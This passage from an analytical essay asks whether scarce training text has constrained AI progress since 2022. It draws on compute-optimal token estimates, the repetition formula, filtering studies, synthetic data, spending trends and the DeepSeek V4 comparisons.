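N = √(5 × 10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 2.0 trillion parameters,

D = 20 × N ≈ 41 trillion tokens.

That is almost thirteen times the 2022 count. The corrected loss formula implies that if xAI had trained on only 3.2 trillion tokens, using each once, no model of any size could have matched Grok 4. Compared with the balanced run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even an infinitely large model trained on that text would improve only as much as if compute had been scaled up 56 times, and Grok 4 used about 143 times the compute of that run.

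The 41 trillion tokens are about 14% of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues later estimated. The true requirement may also be lower, because the compute estimate covers all of Grok 4's training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes instead of training on web text. If reinforcement learning had used half the compute, the other half would have required 29 trillion tokens.

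Sparse models push the requirement up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so by the usual formula its pretraining took

6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V4-Flash used almost exactly as much training compute as PaLM, but on 41 times as much text. It scores 88.7% on MMLU, compared with PaLM's 69.3%, though it also benefited from four years of other improvements. A sparse model uses so little compute per token that developers can train it on many more tokens, so they may run short of text at a compute budget where they would not with a dense model.

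DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter. A developer who kept that ratio with Grok 4's compute would need about 237 trillion tokens, most of the estimated public stock. A developer short of text could instead activate more parameters per token. But at ratios this high, the supply of text might begin to matter well before dense models trained on 20 tokens per parameter would exhaust it.

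### Reading the same text again

Repetition is the cheapest way to stretch a collection. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R*, which they estimate at about 15.4, sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. The table applies the formula to the 3.2 trillion tokens counted in 2022.

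| Passes through the text | Worth this many passes over new text | Effective tokens from 3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 12 trillion |
| 16 | 10.6 | 34 trillion |
| 40 | 15.2 | 49 trillion |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 52 trillion |

The first few repeats are almost as useful as new text, but repeating beyond about 40 passes adds little. By this formula, 3.2 trillion tokens could have replaced the 41 trillion suited to Grok 4's compute, but only after about 23 passes. The model would have processed 74 trillion tokens, using 1.8 times the compute.

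That extrapolates the formula far beyond the 2023 experiments, whose largest models had about 9 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding parameters helps less when the text is repeated. A two-trillion-parameter model might well overfit sooner.

By 2025, researchers were studying how best to train a model on a fixed collection of text with unlimited compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 200 million tokens. When they only added parameters and passes over the text, the models eventually overfitted. They largely fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual value. Larger models then kept improving.

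They did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated the loss that all these methods combined would reach with unlimited compute, and found that their baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single model to imitate the group. This model had an eighth of the group's parameters and kept 83% of the benefit.

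In this experiment, compute does replace text, which is impossible beyond a point according to the 2022 argument. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold at larger scale, because DeepSeek's training set is about 165,000 times larger than the one used here. If the full gain did hold, it would be like having five times as much text. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth in Nardo's study, that would postpone a shortage by about two years.

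### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from each token by choosing their training data carefully. They commonly train a small classifier to predict which documents will improve a model, then discard the rest.

In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that measured the value of better text separately from that of better model recipes (the architecture, optimizer and training settings). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on different combinations with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, because each collection has its own unavoidable loss and so losses could not be compared. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

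At the largest budget, the change in text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the change in recipe by a factor of 3.7. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, while the newest, UltraFineWeb, is a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. Moving from the 2019 text and recipe to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

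The researchers acknowledged limits to these results. Training GPT-3 took more than 30,000 times their largest compute budget, and poor text does more harm to small models because they have so little capacity. Larger models may cope with mediocre text, so filtering may matter less for them. Some newer architectures mainly make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents and court opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because these tests reward ordinary English prose.

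Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite ranking. They put the gain from data selection at a factor of three or less, call the estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their total, most of which they attribute to the switch to transformers. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure progress by loss, and a filter that favours clear explanations can raise test scores a great deal while doing little to improve the prediction of ordinary web pages. They also start from 2012, before transformers existed. The factor of 12 is therefore believable for test scores at small scale, but it does not measure the share of all progress that came from text.

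Filtering makes the average token more useful but reduces the supply, because it discards most of the text. Suppose a developer keeps the best tenth of a collection and trains on it four times. This is worth 37% of one pass through the whole collection under the repetition formula, so filtering helps only if the kept tokens are at least 2.7 times as useful as the collection's average token.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) adds that better filters may have lowered the return on extra text. When developers could not tell good pages from bad, each additional batch of web text brought in a few more good ones. Once a filter has found most of the good pages, adding more text mainly adds worse pages.

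Some developers have returned to text they had previously passed over. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI trained a classifier to recover rare knowledge from web pages of medium to low quality, and gathered 28% more distinct code than before. This suggests that the company is finding good text harder to get, although it may simply have wanted its model to know more obscure facts.

### Text written by models

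In 2022, readers argued about whether models could write their own training text. Developers now generate trillions of tokens of it. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text and some 800 billion of code. It generated about 1 trillion tokens in other languages, either as part of the web text or in addition to it. The company had models rephrase good human-written documents, for example by turning a page into questions and answers, making its tone more instructive or packing the information more densely.

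Generating text with a model is cheap compared with hiring writers. A model with an assumed 8 billion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, at 2N operations per token. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the 6ND formula with 13 billion active parameters. Generating the text would have added roughly a tenth to the training compute.

Good human-written Korean text is scarce compared with English, so Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens with its own and other open models. The machine-written share reached 64% in the later phases of training. This is direct evidence that a shortage of text affected training in one language, while plenty of text remained worldwide.

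Neither company shows how its model would have done without the generated text. Sirovatka and colleagues point to strong test results for the whole model, but that model also differs from its rivals in many other ways. Such omissions are typical of reports on new models. In Türkoğlu's sample, only 19 of 73 claims about new architectures or training methods came with a comparison that changed only that architecture or method.

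*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study of more than a thousand models trained on different blends of text, found more mixed results. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and model-written textbook-style passages did notably worse in many subjects.

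On this evidence, rephrased text can supplement human writing but is a poor replacement for it, which makes sense because rephrasing adds no facts. It does show the model the same material in different wording, which may be why it works better than repeating the original page. The amount of human text still matters, because in a blend that is one third rephrased text, there can be only half as much rephrased text as human text.

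Developers are also wary of machine-written text that they did not ask for. DeepSeek removes mass-generated and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Filtering has so far been enough for DeepSeek to assemble more than 32 trillion tokens, though it was reasonable to worry in 2022 that machine-written pages would fill the web.

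### Whether developers held back spending

Capital spending on AI has kept growing into 2026. If text had replaced money as the limit on training, companies should have had trouble finding a use for more chips. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that spending on training runs was growing about 2.6-fold a year. Combined with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, this gives 3.5-fold yearly growth in training compute.

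Total spending is weak evidence of whether text is scarce, though, because a company short of text can spend its money on something else. Pretraining is the stage that uses web text, and the largest known pretraining runs in spring 2025 were those for xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Neither model seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. Press reports mostly blamed a lack of good text. Redwood Research notes that the public evidence would look the same if good text were available but further training on it brought little improvement.

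Under the scaling laws, returns to compute diminish no matter how much text is available. By Epoch AI's corrected fit, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the avoidable loss. That is still more than the 14% by which Chinchilla improved on Gopher, so diminishing returns alone do not quite explain the disappointment.

Other causes were unrelated to text. OpenAI probably gave GPT-4.5 less effective reinforcement learning than its smaller models, because reinforcement learning is inconvenient with such a large model, and people were comparing it with models that had learned to reason at length. xAI appears to have made Grok 3 smaller than was compute-optimal so that it would be cheaper to run and to train further, which lowered its quality somewhat. Companies also avoid very long training runs when methods are improving quickly, because they cannot use anything discovered after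 a run starts in that run.

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning offered better returns. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for it on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model. Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's entire pretraining, and that companies could increase that amount another 30-fold with the chips they already owned. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5. Its explanation was that OpenAI could get better results by giving a smaller model more reasoning training, and didn't have time to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale before competitors acted.

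Developers did hold back from larger pretraining runs for a while and spent the compute elsewhere. Either a shortage of text or the discovery of a better use for their chips would have encouraged this. Both probably contributed, but how much each did cannot be determined from the spending record.

DeepSeek's two V4 models offer a more direct comparison. The company trained them on nearly the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but by the 6ND formula the larger used 3.9 times as much compute. The scores below were measured after pretraining, before any further training.

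| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | 93.6 | 90.9 |

With almost no additional text, the extra compute nearly doubled the scores for factual recall. It raised scores much less on the exam questions, where the smaller model was already close to the top, and did not raise them on school mathematics. At this scale, about 10²⁵ FLOP, more compute could still produce a better model without more text. V4-Pro has 20.6 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters, which is far more than the undertrained models of 2022 had. The comparison does not show whether extra compute would also help without more text in runs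 50 times larger, such as Grok 4's.

### Main constraint or a drag on progress

People who follow these trends still disagree about how much data matters. Some practitioners argue that data is the main constraint and that forecasters have hidden this by counting better data as "algorithmic progress". In their view, most of the improvement in 2025 models came from training on text that matches what people want models to do, including huge amounts of worked mathematics, code and questions with answers. If they are right, a GPT-4-sized model trained on more text of the kind used for GPT-3 would be far worse than GPT-4.

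Their favourite example is Llama 2 and Qwen3, which they argue are close to identical in design even though Qwen3 is much stronger. Türkoğlu's comparison of published code supports the claim about design. In the standard software library, Qwen3's attention mechanism differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an option that is off by default. The training sets differ far more, at 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. But as Türkoğlu warns, two lines can matter a great deal in training, and the code does not record differences in data, scale or training method. The example is consistent with the view but does not isolate the effect of data, because training a model of the same size on 18 times as much text also takes 18 times the compute.

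The experiment with yearly recipes and collections supports this position more strongly, but it also suggests a future problem. Most of the collections tested are different selections from the same web archive, and developers can improve a selection from a fixed archive only a limited number of times. If machine-written text added little, pretraining would then lose its main source of progress so far. The researchers said they had no particular reason to expect this, but had not tested it.

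Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by contrast, concedes that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. According to the paper, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

The essay is mainly about a future in which AI systems do most AI research and improve one another quickly. It argues that better methods, by definition, get the same ability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can test them on the same text repeatedly, so such progress would not need a growing supply of text. It would still face two difficulties. Developers now improve their data by extracting what skilled people already know, but once models surpass those people, developers will have to create better examples from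 scratch. Models will also have to learn new techniques without the millions of tutorials and forum posts from which they learned the old ones. Forethought expects each difficulty to make every step harder by about the same amount, so progress would be slower but could still speed up over time. The author would be surprised if the two together made the process take more than twice as long.

This argument depends on how much past progress came from methods. The essay acknowledges that much of this progress may really have come from better data, in which case forecasts that extrapolate it would be too aggressive. If the factors of 12 for text and 3.7 for recipes also held for large models, this would seriously weaken the argument. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable methods help only as training runs grow. Forethought treats this as a shortage of compute, which is fair,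 but compute-optimal runs also need more text as they grow, unless developers repeat or generate it.

The milder view fits the record since 2022 better. Training sets grew to ten times the supposed limit, additional compute still improved a model trained on the same text, and developers found other uses for their chips when pretraining disappointed them. None of this refutes the claim that data explains most of the improvement, since data could be responsible for most past gains without being about to run out.

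### Examples of skilled work

Part of the disagreement comes from using "data" to mean several things. Forethought distinguishes quantity (more data of a kind that developers already have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (data on skills that are missing altogether). The 2022 argument was about quantity, but much of what developers lacked by 2026 was coverage.

The web has many finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but hardly any record of an analyst building one, including the false starts, checks and corrections. A language model could be trained on all 300 trillion tokens of public text and still have seen very few examples of this work. The same is true of running a factory machine, or deciding which research idea is worth a month of effort.

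To fill this gap, developers pay skilled people for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Developers also build environments for reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks, such as reproducing a piece of software, whose results are checked automatically. In May 2025, Redwood Research believed that the supply of useful environments was the main limit on reinforcement learning, but it expected companies to catch up quickly. How quickly would depend on whether people had to build the environments by hand or models could generate them.

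Pretraining data has shifted in the same way. SK Telecom greatly increased the share of software-engineering work and records of models using tools in the data for A.X K2, and DeepSeek added similar data partway through V4's training.

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per person per year, this would cost about $33 million per occupation, which is small compared with the cost of the largest training runs. Today's models might not learn a job from 300 years of recordings, since they need far more examples than people do, and the estimate assumes that future models will be much better at learning. Many companies would also refuse to share such records, because their way of working sets them apart from competitors.

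Even so, developers can relieve this shortage with money, unlike the older shortage of text. A large developer can buy a few hundred person-years of recorded work, but paying people to write enough new text for a training set would cost hundreds of times more than the compute to train on it.
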